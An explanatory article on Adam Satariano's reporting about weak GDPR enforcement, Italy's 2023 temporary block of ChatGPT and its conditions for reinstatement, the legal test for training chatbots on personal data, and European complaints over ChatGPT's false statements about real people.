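# Adam Satariano's reporting on Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban and European privacy enforcement against generative AI

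## Who is Adam Satariano, and what had he reported about European privacy law before ChatGPT?

Adam Satariano is a technology correspondent at The New York Times who focuses on digital policy, according to his contributor page at Lawfare. On 31 March 2023 he reported that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had temporarily blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Garante acted under the European Union's main privacy law. In April 2020 Satariano had reported that regulators had barely used that law against the largest technology companies.

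### The basic rules of the GDPR

The law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018. It governs the use of personal data, which means any information about an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name, a phone number, a record of someone's movements, or a forum comment that a reader could trace to its writer. Information stays personal data after someone publishes it, which matters a great deal to anyone who copies large parts of the web.

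Nobody may use personal data without a legal basis, and Article 6 lists six. One is the person's consent. The others cover uses necessary for a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or a "legitimate interest". A company that relies on legitimate interest needs no consent, but the interest must be lawful, the use must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. The company makes that assessment first, and a regulator may disagree years later.

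A company that collects data directly from someone must also explain at that moment who it is, why it wants the data and which legal basis it relies on. If it gets the data elsewhere, it generally has a month at most to inform the person, unless doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

People can then ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected, have data erased and object to its use. These rights have limits. Erasure applies only in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs the data or never had a legal basis for using it. If someone objects to a use based on legitimate interest, the company must stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue.

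The maximum fine for the most serious breaches, which include using data without a legal basis and ignoring people's rights, is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 4% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

Besides issuing fines, regulators can warn or reprimand a company, order changes, or limit or ban its use of data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the body in which national authorities agree on common interpretations of the law. In its *Contribution to the evaluation of the GDPR* (2020), 13 national authorities reported that they had already imposed such a limit or ban. Italy's was one of them, three years before it did the same to ChatGPT.

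### How the one-stop-shop works

Under Articles 55 and 56 of the GDPR, each national authority enforces the regulation on its own territory. If a company has an establishment in the EU, however, the authority in the country of its main or only establishment acts as the lead authority for cross-border cases, an arrangement called the one-stop-shop. The European Data Protection Board notes in its guidelines that a lead authority needs to be identified only when the processing crosses borders.

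Suppose a US company runs a photo app across Europe from a single EU office in Dublin, and a user in Munich complains to her local authority. The case goes to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), so the company deals with one investigator and receives one decision. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the DPC does not accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the point with a binding decision.

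If the same company has no EU office, it has no establishment there and therefore no lead authority, so only the territorial rule applies. The authorities in Munich, Rome and Paris can each open a case on their own timetable and issue orders and fines. OpenAI was in this position when the Garante acted against it in 2023, though who could fine the company was later disputed.

A company therefore largely picks its regulator when it picks its European headquarters, and its reasons may have nothing to do with privacy. In *Europe's privacy laws are tough*, a Fortune profile of the Irish commissioner Helen Dixon, Meyer (2019) pointed to Ireland's headline corporate tax rate of 12.5%, against an EU average of 22.5%. Google, Apple, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft had all settled there. So Dixon's office, which had 27 employees when she took over in 2014, became the main privacy regulator for much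 of Silicon Valley.

### The April 2020 article

Satariano wrote *Europe's Privacy Law Hasn't Shown Its Teeth, Frustrating Advocates*, which ran in The New York Times on 27 April 2020, a month before the GDPR's second anniversary. Its central claim, which he made in his own voice, was that the law was struggling to fulfil its promise. He blamed a lack of enforcement, poor funding, small staffs and stalling by the companies, citing budget and staffing figures and interviews with government officials.

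He reported that in nearly two years regulators had penalised one giant technology company, Google, which was fined €50 million, or about a tenth of its daily sales. (On that ratio, the 4% ceiling would have been roughly €7 billion.) Facebook, Amazon and Twitter had received no major fine.

Much of the article was about Ireland. The DPC was leading 127 investigations, more than any other authority in Europe, but had not issued any GDPR penalties. Its budget of €16.9 million ranked sixth among European data protection agencies. It had asked for an extra €5.9 million the year before and got a third of that. In a February survey, 21 of 30 authorities said they did not have enough resources.

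These figures mostly match their source documents, though some of the wording is loose. The 127 comes from *Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (2020), a report by Johnny Ryan and Alan Toner for Brave, the web browser company. They counted lead-authority cases in an EU database and warned that the numbers were undercounts, because one entry can cover several matters and some complaints are never entered. "Investigations" is Satariano's word for these cases, and the real caseload was probably larger. The €16.9 million was a forecast for 2020. The European Data Protection Board collected it from the authorities, along with the 21 answers about resources.

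Right after the survey result, Satariano turned to Luxembourg, Amazon's regulator, and compared its yearly budget to about ten minutes of Amazon's sales. Luxembourg was among the nine that told the EDPB they had enough resources, though a reader would naturally take it for one of the 21 that did not. Ireland's DPC said its resources fell short overall, but that it was properly equipped for the cooperation with other authorities that cross-border cases require. Lack of money was clearly part of the problem, but these answers make it harder to treat it as the whole problem.

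By the end of November 2019, 22 authorities had issued about 785 fines between them, according to the same EDPB report. Action against the largest technology companies was lacking, and Satariano's sentence about Google was worded narrowly enough to be accurate. He did have to correct the first version of the article, which said that California and New York both had similar privacy laws. He removed the reference to New York a day later.

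### Critics and defenders

Ryan was the article's leading critic and the source of some of its numbers. He told Satariano that without strong enforcement and investment, "this law is a fantasy." Satariano disclosed that Ryan was Brave's chief policy officer, that Brave sold privacy as a feature, and that Ryan had a complaint against Google pending before the Irish regulator.

In their own report, Ryan and Toner more specifically blamed national governments and largely excused the regulators. Half of Europe's national authorities had budgets of €5 million or less, and together the EU's authorities had 305 technical specialists for private-sector cases. Ryan and Toner argued that regulators held back even from clear violations because they could not afford to defend a decision in court against a company with far more lawyers. They wanted governments to give regulators more money, and Ryan was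 asking the EU to penalise those that did not.

Ulrich Kelber, who chaired Germany's data protection authority, agreed that enforcement and funds were lacking. He went further by proposing that countries pool resources and share investigations of the biggest companies, which would have weakened the link between where a company had its headquarters and which country regulated it. Kelber was probably not just seeking money for his own office, since Germany's agencies, including the regional ones, had the highest budget in the EU at about €85 million.

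Eduardo Ustaran defended the GDPR mainly by calling it a long-term project that could not be judged after only two years. He led the privacy practice at Hogan Lovells, a law firm with many large corporate clients. Supporters also credited the law with new privacy policies at Facebook and Google, and expected a batch of rulings on big companies within months.

Dixon, whose office was responsible for the missing penalties, gave it an "A for effort" and something between a C-plus and a B-minus for output. She agreed with the critics about the budget and partly about the companies' stalling. Facebook had raised a stream of procedural questions that her staff had to answer before cases could advance, and Google had been slow to declare where its European headquarters would be. But she put some of the blame on the advocates. Her office had to respond to every complaint, more than 12,000 since 2018,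 and people like Ryan were filing complaints that called for investigations of whole industries. She said that fines would come, but that the law did not allow her to take on an entire sector.

Dixon had given Meyer another reason for the pace six months earlier. The companies would probably challenge any adverse ruling in court, so each decision had to be able to survive an appeal. Max Schrems, the Austrian activist who co-founded the privacy group noyb, accepted that a first major decision takes longer, but he still thought that a right that takes two years to enforce exists only on paper. They seem to me to dispute too few of the facts for counting cases to settle the disagreement. Dixon was weighing the risk of losing in court, while Schrems was weighing the harm to people in the meantime.

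Dixon also argued that fines are a poor measure of a regulator, because a regulator can change what a company does without imposing one. Her example was Facebook's dating service. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Facebook dating feature* (2020), Facebook first told the DPC about the service on 3 February 2020, ten days before the planned EU launch, and provided no documents on its impact assessment, the written analysis of risks to users. On 10 February, officers inspected Facebook's Dublin premises and gathered the documents themselves. The next evening, Facebook told the DPC it had postponed the launch. Facebook disputed part of this account, saying it had shared the assessment when asked (Engadget, 2020).

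The episode took nine days, whereas a fine takes years, which gives Dixon's position some support. But the case was a favourable one for her because the DPC could threaten Facebook's launch date. The complaints that Ryan and Schrems cared about concerned advertising systems that were already running and earning money, so delay suited the company.

### Ireland's record since 2020

Ireland has since issued large fines. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the total from May 2018 to the end of 2025 at €4.04 billion. By then the office had 295 staff and €29.12 million in annual funding. Ireland has issued eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, including the record €1.2 billion fine against Facebook's owner Meta in 2023, according to a law firm's survey covered in RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued*.

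According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the DPC's fines had reached about €4.5 billion by September 2026, of which companies had paid barely €20 million. That is less than half of one percent. Foxe explained in *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines* that the DPC cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and that an appeal blocks collection until the court has heard it. Satariano's critics had correctly warned in 2020 that appeals could drag cases out for several more years.

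Slow enforcement also remained a grievance. By 2021 Ryan had moved to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) and now criticised the regulator. ICCL's *2021 DPA report* (2021) described EU enforcement against big technology companies as paralysed by Ireland's failure to deliver draft decisions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) later added procedural rules for how authorities enforce the GDPR.

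Some of the cases that were open when Satariano wrote have only just closed. In November 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Tinder's operator €11 million for giving users incomplete copies of their data, after an inquiry that began in January 2020 (European Data Protection Board, *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million*, 2026). Two months earlier it had fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data, after an inquiry that began in February 2020 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Google has since challenged that fine in court (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

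## What did he report when Italy blocked ChatGPT, and what had the regulator ordered?

A bug exposed ChatGPT users' data on 20 March 2023, and the Garante issued its order against OpenAI ten days later, on 30 March. Ireland's inquiries into Google and Tinder were already three years old by then. The Garante announced the order the next day, and Satariano reported it in The New York Times under the headline *ChatGPT Is Banned in Italy Over Privacy Concerns*.

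### The article of 31 March

Satariano reported on the first known case of a government blocking ChatGPT. He wrote that the Italian regulator had accused OpenAI of unlawfully collecting users' personal data and having no system to check their ages. The regulator had ordered the company to block users in Italy and given it 20 days to respond, with a possible fine up to the GDPR maximum. He included OpenAI's statement and mentioned a call that week for a moratorium on advanced AI. His own commentary was limited to presenting the block as a sign of policy challenges to come.

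The newspaper was sensible to include the word "known" in its claim. MultiLingual's *School districts, businesses, and now countries* repeated the claim and added that OpenAI had chosen not to offer ChatGPT in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an economics paper on the Italian block, counts China, Russia and North Korea as countries that had banned ChatGPT earlier, without distinguishing a government ban from OpenAI's choice not to offer the service.

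*Italy bans ChatGPT* (Meyer, 2023), a same-day report for Fortune, gives more of OpenAI's statement. The company said it had disabled ChatGPT in Italy, believed it complied with the GDPR, and worked to reduce the personal data in its training material. It also looked forward to "educating" the regulator about how its systems worked. Meyer also cites internal projections that put OpenAI's 2022 revenue below $30 million. A fine of 4% of that revenue would be at most $1.2 million, so the law's higher, fixed limit of €20 million applied.

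The moratorium call was an open letter of 29 March, signed by Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It asked OpenAI and its competitors to pause work on their next generation of models for at least six months. A day later, the European Consumer Organisation, BEUC, asked regulators to investigate ChatGPT. Meyer saw a "sense of panic" behind the Italian order. Scudiero (2023) went further in the Il Foglio article *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, arguing that the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, had in effect granted the letter's request.

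The order's text gives little support to that reading. Stanzione did not mention the letter or the dangers of more powerful models, and every ground he gave came from ordinary privacy law. The timing may well have made the Garante bolder, but Satariano connected the two events more loosely, as happening in the same week, and that fits the evidence better.

### The text of order no. 112

The Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) is a short document with four findings:

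- OpenAI gave no information to ChatGPT's users, or to the other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data and using them to train its algorithms.
- ChatGPT's answers about people did not always match the facts, which made the processing inaccurate.
- Nobody checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

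The Garante concluded from these that OpenAI had breached five articles of the GDPR. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list them as Article 5 (general principles), Article 6 (legal basis), Article 8 (children's consent), Article 13 (information), and Article 25 (building data protection into a product's design).

The Garante's order includes both grounds Satariano reported, unlawful collection and missing age checks, but his phrase "from users" is too narrow. The Garante also mentioned "those whose data are used by the service", which includes anyone whose name, forum posts or biography OpenAI had copied from the web. The training data could therefore include information about people who had never used ChatGPT. They had no account settings to change or privacy policy to accept, and probably didn't know they were affected.

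The Garante itself had encouraged the narrower version. *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), a report of the announcement by the Italian news agency AGI, describes a limitation on the data of "Italian users". But the Garante's English version of the announcement, *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), also mentions other people whose data OpenAI had collected, and introduces the "massive collection" for training with the words "more importantly". A careful reader on deadline could have found the wider group there. The order itself is imprecise on this point, since it cites Article 13, which governs data a company collects directly from a person, but not Article 14, which governs data from elsewhere.

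The second difference is in what the Garante told OpenAI to do. The order imposes a provisional limitation of processing, a temporary restriction on the use of personal data, for everyone in Italy, but doesn't tell OpenAI to block anyone. Casilli (2023), in *ChatGPT banned over data privacy*, emphasized this, pointing out that ChatGPT stayed available in Italy after the announcement until OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that evening that the company was withdrawing it. Casilli thought the withdrawal was a corporate choice, presumably made to win public sympathy and pressure the regulator.

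He was right about the legal form, but his claim that the company "still had time" to fix the problems is weaker. The limitation took effect when OpenAI received the order. The 20 days were for telling the Garante what it had done and for justifying itself, so Meyer was also imprecise when he wrote that OpenAI had 20 days to comply. A company cannot run accounts and answer questions for people in Italy without processing their data, so for users the order amounted to a block. The Garante seems to have understood it that way, since it later wrote about the service's "reactivation". Satariano's wording was legally loose but described the practical effect fairly.

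Read literally, the order required much more than blocking users in Italy, since a person in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Rome. On the day, Meyer wrote that it was unclear whether the Garante also wanted ChatGPT to stop producing information about Italians. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the same mismatch in technical terms: the restriction applied to the service in Italy, but the disputed processing had already shaped the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Blocking access in one country does not change those numbers.

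The order was also unusually harsh for a temporary measure, because ignoring it carried a possible criminal penalty under Italian law as well as the fine. Stanzione had signed it alone, under an emergency rule for cases too urgent to wait for the Garante's four-member panel. It would have lapsed if the panel had not ratified it at its next meeting, within 30 days.

### The data breach of 20 March

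OpenAI's own account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, traces the breach to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that the company's servers used to fetch stored user information. The servers shared a pool of connections to the store. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer could stay in the connection and go to the next person who used it. Usually this produced an error, but sometimes the leftover data was of the right type and the user saw a stranger's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

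Some people saw the titles of other users' conversations, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window: names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's payment data had reached someone else, because for that to happen a subscriber had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page during those hours. It fixed the bug, notified the affected subscribers and apologised.

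Order no. 112 never mentions the breach and refers only to "numerous media reports" about how ChatGPT worked. But the Garante's announcement of 31 March mentioned the breach before any of its findings, which made it easy to mistake the breach for the reason behind the order. The Associated Press later described the order as a stop during an investigation of "a possible data breach". The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), its final decision in the case, traces the inquiry to press reports about the bug. The breach led the Garante to look at ChatGPT, but it then objected mostly to how OpenAI normally ran the service. None of the conditions it later set for ChatGPT's return dealt with security.

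### From the shutdown to the return

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting. Its top managers spoke with the panel by videoconference on 5 April, and on 6 and 7 April the company sent letters promising to cooperate and asking the Garante to lift the limitation. The panel instead ratified Stanzione's order on 8 April. Three days later it adopted order no. 114, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set nine conditions. If OpenAI met seven of them by 30 April, the Garante would suspend the limitation.

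ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. The last column of the table relies mainly on two reports of what users found, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (Chan, Associated Press, 2023) and *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (The Next Web, 2023).

| What order no. 114 required | Deadline | Position at the return |
|---|---|---|
| A public notice telling users and non-users how OpenAI uses data for training, and what rights they have | 30 April | New privacy policy and help pages |
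| A tool for people in Italy, including non-users, to object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | An objection form for people in the EU |
| A tool to correct false personal data in ChatGPT's answers, or to erase the data if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Erasure only |
| A link to the notice at sign-up, and a display of it to existing users when they return | 30 April | Links on the sign-up and log-in pages and in a "welcome back" box |
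| A new legal basis for training on users' data: consent or legitimate interest, with no reference to a contract | 30 April | Legitimate interest |
| A tool for users to object to that training, if OpenAI chose legitimate interest | 30 April | An opt-out form |
| An age gate that relies on the age a user declares | 30 April | A confirmation box and a date-of-birth field |
| A plan for real age verification, to keep out children under 13 and older minors without parental consent | Plan by 31 May, rollout from 30 September | Outstanding |
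| An information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Outstanding |

Some of these changes were more limited than they look in a table. According to ThePrint, people who wanted to object had to supply detailed personal information and prompts as evidence that ChatGPT processed their data, which is a lot to ask of someone who does not use ChatGPT. The help pages that OpenAI sent to journalists were in English, and a spokeswoman did not immediately tell Chan whether Italian versions existed.

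The age gate was also less strict than the one the Garante first described. In its press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), the regulator expected new users to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI let in users aged 13 to 18 who said they had a parent's permission. A child could get past either version by lying, which is why the Garante also wanted a plan to verify ages.

Correcting false information was a more basic problem. The Garante had found that ChatGPT produced false information about people, and OpenAI replied that correcting a specific error was "technically impossible" for the time being. Order no. 114 had allowed for this by accepting erasure instead. The accuracy finding was therefore still unresolved when ChatGPT came back, and people could ask OpenAI to erase false data about them but not to correct it.

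The conditions also left the Garante's most serious finding partly unaddressed. On 30 March it had objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data. The condition on legal basis covered only the data of ChatGPT's users, such as their conversations. OpenAI had to give people whose data came from the web a notice and ways to object or to have their data corrected or erased, but the Garante did not specify a legal basis for using that data. It also reserved the right to check later which legal basis OpenAI chose for users' data.

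OpenAI said it had "addressed or clarified" the issues. The Garante's statement, quoted in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), was more cautious and mostly repeated what the company had told it about the changes. The regulator had suspended the limitation without revoking it, and its investigation continued, eventually leading to a fine. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) noted that the review would continue within a new EDPB task force. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* also warned that the matter was not over.

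### The argument over the block

An article in Bollettino ADAPT (2023) described Italian reactions to the block as mostly negative, as though the Garante were obstructing technological progress. One minister called the block "disproportionate", according to Cyber Security Hub's *Italy bans ChatGPT over data privacy concerns*. The industry experts in ITPro's *Italy’s ChatGPT ban branded an “overreaction” by experts* saw it as an obstacle to innovation and a distraction from legitimate concerns about AI and privacy. Scudiero objected that the age checks would require more AI and complicate OpenAI's handling of personal data.

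Lawyers also criticised the order. On 2 April the lawyer Carlo Blengino wrote in a mailing-list message, quoted in a reply by Benedetto (2023), that it left him very perplexed. Stanzione had claimed the matter was too urgent for him to convene his colleagues, but had not explained why. In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, Pollicino and De Gregorio (2023) questioned whether the measure was effective and proportionate, and regretted the lack of European coordination. Italy had been able to act quickly and alone because OpenAI was outside the one-stop-shop.

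Law professors Aloisi and De Stefano (2023) defended the Garante in *Generative AI needs more than a light touch*. They argued that the GDPR plainly gave it this power, that foreign companies must follow the same rules as European ones, and that privacy law was one of the few laws in force that covered the earliest stages of building an AI system. They compared OpenAI to a carmaker that stops selling cars in a country when told to install seat belts. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the Garante had restricted the processing with immediate effect, and a carmaker under a similar order would also stop selling until it had installed the belts. OpenAI was back within a month with most of the changes made.

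The critics' best evidence that the ban was disproportionate is order no. 114 itself. The Garante issued its nine conditions under its separate power to order changes by a set date. It could have used that power on 30 March and left ChatGPT running. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would then have offered a meeting within four days. Dixon's inspectors had got quick results from Facebook in 2020 when a product launch was at stake, and the Garante had similar leverage while ChatGPT was blocked across Italy. But it had not tried a milder measure first, and the order does not explain why a deadline would have failed.

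The economic criticism was easier to test because the block began suddenly and affected only one country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* compared programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to bypass internet restrictions. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), with a larger sample, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

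*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) described a study of share prices by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore, who concluded that the block had hurt Italian businesses. Share prices reflect what investors expect, including the chance that a temporary restriction will last or spread, so they are weak evidence about work lost during those four weeks. The programming data measure work more directly and suggest a short disruption that some people avoided by getting around the block. They do not show the lasting damage to Italy's competitiveness that the louder critics had feared.

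## Can companies lawfully train chatbots on Europeans' personal data?

By December 2023, ChatGPT had been back in Italy for seven months, and the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, its separate law on artificial intelligence. On 6 December, Satariano's newspaper, The New York Times, published a long account of those talks and of similar efforts elsewhere. *How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.'s Harms* (2023) mainly argued that governments were losing a battle to regulate AI, and that in the absence of rules, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were policing themselves.

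The newspaper had good evidence for this on the AI Act. EU leaders introduced the draft in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and focused on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised the European Commission, sent back 20 pages of comments on a draft and said its list of high-risk uses excluded ChatGPT and most other AI systems. By October 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for general-purpose models. Even if negotiators reached a deal, nobody expected the law to take effect for at least 18 months.

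But the GDPR already applied to anyone who trained a chatbot on Europeans' personal data, and regulators were using it, so "vacuum" is too strong a word for Europe. Italy's investigation of OpenAI was still open, the EDPB had set up a taskforce to coordinate the national inquiries into ChatGPT, and Poland's regulator was looking into a complaint. The New York Times mentioned neither these cases nor the GDPR, though it did note that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how OpenAI handled user data, another use of older law.

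Much of what worried the newspaper's sources, such as lost jobs and disinformation, lies largely outside privacy law. The remark about self-policing is partly true under the GDPR, because companies first assess their own legitimate interest. By the end of 2023, no European regulator had made a final decision on whether OpenAI could train on text copied from the web.

### The legitimate interest test

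OpenAI and Meta both rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for training on personal data. Chatbot developers have few alternatives. They cannot realistically get consent from everyone whose name appears on a web page, and they have no contract with most of those people.

In September 2024 Ireland's DPC asked the EDPB how a company could show that this was appropriate, since the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It left rulings on individual companies to the national authorities but set out how they should apply the three-part test. A company must pass all three parts.

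- **Interest.** The company's interest must be lawful, precisely described, and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users may qualify.
- **Necessity.** Using personal data must actually serve that interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. If a model that involves no personal data would do, the company does not need the data.
- **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

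In a hypothetical case, someone wrote on a small town's internet forum in 2015 that Eva Lindner, who runs the bakery, was three months behind on her rent. Ten years later, a company copies the forum, along with billions of other pages, to train a chatbot.

The company should have little trouble showing a legitimate interest, provided it has written down what kind of chatbot it is building. A hope that the data might be useful someday would be too speculative.

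Necessity is harder to show. The post may help a model learn how people write about money, but Lindner's name adds nothing to that. The company could replace it with an invented name before training, a measure that the EDPB considers particularly suitable for language models. But a chatbot needs the names of prime ministers to answer questions about them, and a filter working through billions of pages will sometimes misclassify a baker as a public figure. OpenAI tries to filter personal information out of its training data, according to CPO Magazine, but cannot guarantee that the filter catches everything.

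Most of the circumstances to be weighed favour Lindner. The post concerns her finances, which the EDPB counts as highly private. She did not write it, has no dealings with the company and may not know it exists. The company can point out that the forum was public, but that is only one circumstance among several. Disclosing the practice in its privacy policy would not settle the matter either, because people do not necessarily expect every use of their data that a company discloses. The company's better argument is that one post is a tiny part of the training text and the chatbot may never repeat it. Regulators may consider how likely harm is.

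The company can also strengthen its case with safeguards, but only those that go beyond what the GDPR already requires count as mitigation. The EDPB suggests skipping sites that ask not to be scraped, for example through a robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors. A company could also leave a gap between collection and training to give people time to act, or let anyone opt out without giving a reason. These last two would help Lindner only if she found out about the post. Excluding the forum or removing the names would protect her without any effort on her part, and should carry more weight. On these facts, a company would probably fail the test if it copied the whole forum and kept the names, and would probably pass if it removed them and respected the forum's wishes. Lindner would still have the right to object.

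The result changes if the post says that Lindner has depression. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data about health, religion, political opinions and certain other sensitive matters unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not an exception. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", but somebody else wrote this post. Kuru (2024) argues that the debate has concentrated too much on legitimate interest, and that Article 9 should apply to training on publicly accessible web data. If so, passing the three-part test is not enough, and large-scale scraping may be very hard to justify because no company can check who published each sensitive detail on billions of pages.

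### What happens to a model after unlawful training

If a regulator decides that the company should never have used Lindner's data, the training will already have finished, and the company may have sold access to the model to thousands of businesses.

The answer depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board concluded that trained models are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract data about the people in the training set, or obtain it through ordinary queries, even by accident. A company that claims its model is anonymous must document this, including how well the model resists attempts to extract its training data.

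If the model is found to contain no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and in the EDPB's view the earlier breach should not affect later use. If it still contains personal data, regulators must decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects the developer's later use of it. Another business that deploys the model should check for itself where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to argue that their models contain no personal data, a claim outsiders will find difficult to test.

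### The ChatGPT taskforce

Some of these ideas had appeared seven months earlier, in May 2024, when the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce published preliminary views on the national investigations. ThePrint reported that the taskforce presented these views as a "common denominator" among the authorities.

The taskforce suggested that OpenAI define precisely what it scrapes, exclude certain sources, such as public social media profiles, and delete or anonymise personal data before training. It also said that public availability alone is not enough to avoid Article 9's restrictions, because the person concerned may not have chosen to make the information public. 5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European 'ChatGPT Taskforce'* (2024) presents the safeguards as a route to compliance, since the taskforce could have declared that scraping had no legal basis.

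The route is demanding. According to the law firm William Fry's summary, *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the taskforce accepted that nobody could examine such large amounts of data case by case, but still expected OpenAI to prove that its safeguards worked. OpenAI also could not use its terms and conditions to make users responsible for the personal data they typed into ChatGPT.

### Posts on X and Facebook

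X and Meta had an advantage over OpenAI because they could train on posts published on their own services. They knew who their users were, and could notify them and offer them a way to refuse.

By late July 2024, X, whose chatbot is called Grok, had introduced a default setting that allowed it to train AI on the posts of more than 60 million people in Europe. In August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to the country's High Court to stop the training. X called the action unwarranted and said users could control the use of their posts through the setting, but it soon agreed to suspend its use of European posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September, X made that commitment permanent and the DPC ended the case.

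But the settlement left the legal question open. The DPC sent its request to the EDPB on the day the court case ended, and in April 2025 it opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

In 2024, Meta planned similar training on Facebook and Instagram posts, also relying on legitimate interest. It paused the plan after talks with the DPC, as William Fry noted, and complained that the delay was a setback for European innovation. In spring 2025, it announced that it would train on adults' public posts and offered users a form to object.

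A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction to stop Meta from training on users' posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and no equally effective, less intrusive alternative. It also gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or make them private.

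The ruling was a limited success for Meta. The judges decided in urgent proceedings after only a summary review, and their reasoning does not apply easily to scraping, because OpenAI cannot notify everyone mentioned on the web. Notices to Facebook users also do not reach everyone those users write about. If Lindner had no Facebook account and her neighbour had complained there about her rent, Meta's notifications would not have reached her.

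Italy's Garante acted more abruptly against companies with no EU establishment. In February 2023 it restricted Replika, a companion chatbot made by the US company Luka, largely because of risks to children, and in 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. In January 2025 it imposed a similar restriction on the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, after they told the regulator they did not operate in Italy and EU law did not apply to them.

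### False statements about real people

Other complaints concern what a chatbot produces about someone. Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, found that ChatGPT credited him with works he had never written. He recounts in *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity* that he spent about three months asking OpenAI what data it held about him, where it came from and how the company used it. He found the replies unclear and sometimes contradictory. At one point OpenAI tried to satisfy him by blocking ChatGPT from generating information about him, although he had asked for an explanation.

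Olejnik complained to the Polish data protection authority in August 2023, alleging that OpenAI had processed his data unfairly and without transparency, mishandled his rights to access and correction, and ignored the duty to build data protection into a product's design. He avoided the Irish regulator partly because of timing. He also argued that the one-stop-shop did not apply because OpenAI's Irish company did not decide how the data was used. He took this argument from the French regulator's 2019 decision to penalise Google.

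The Polish authority opened an investigation. Its deputy president, Jakub Groszkowski, commented publicly on the case, and the authority's summary included the allegation that OpenAI had ignored a request for correction, according to Mobile World Live. On 20 May 2025, almost 21 months after the complaint, Newman (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* that the authority's president expected to decide soon.

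In April 2024, noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT had repeatedly given wrong dates for Max Schrems's birthday without indicating that it lacked a reliable source, according to CPO Magazine. The error was fairly harmless but easy to prove. OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block the date, but only by filtering out all other information about him.

noyb's complaint of March 2025 concerned much greater harm. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It produced a story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crime was fictional, but the story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator and asked for a fine and for changes to the model. OpenAI replied that the answer came from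 an older version of ChatGPT, and that it had since added web search to improve accuracy. noyb accepted that the story no longer appeared, but suspected that the false information could remain inside the model.

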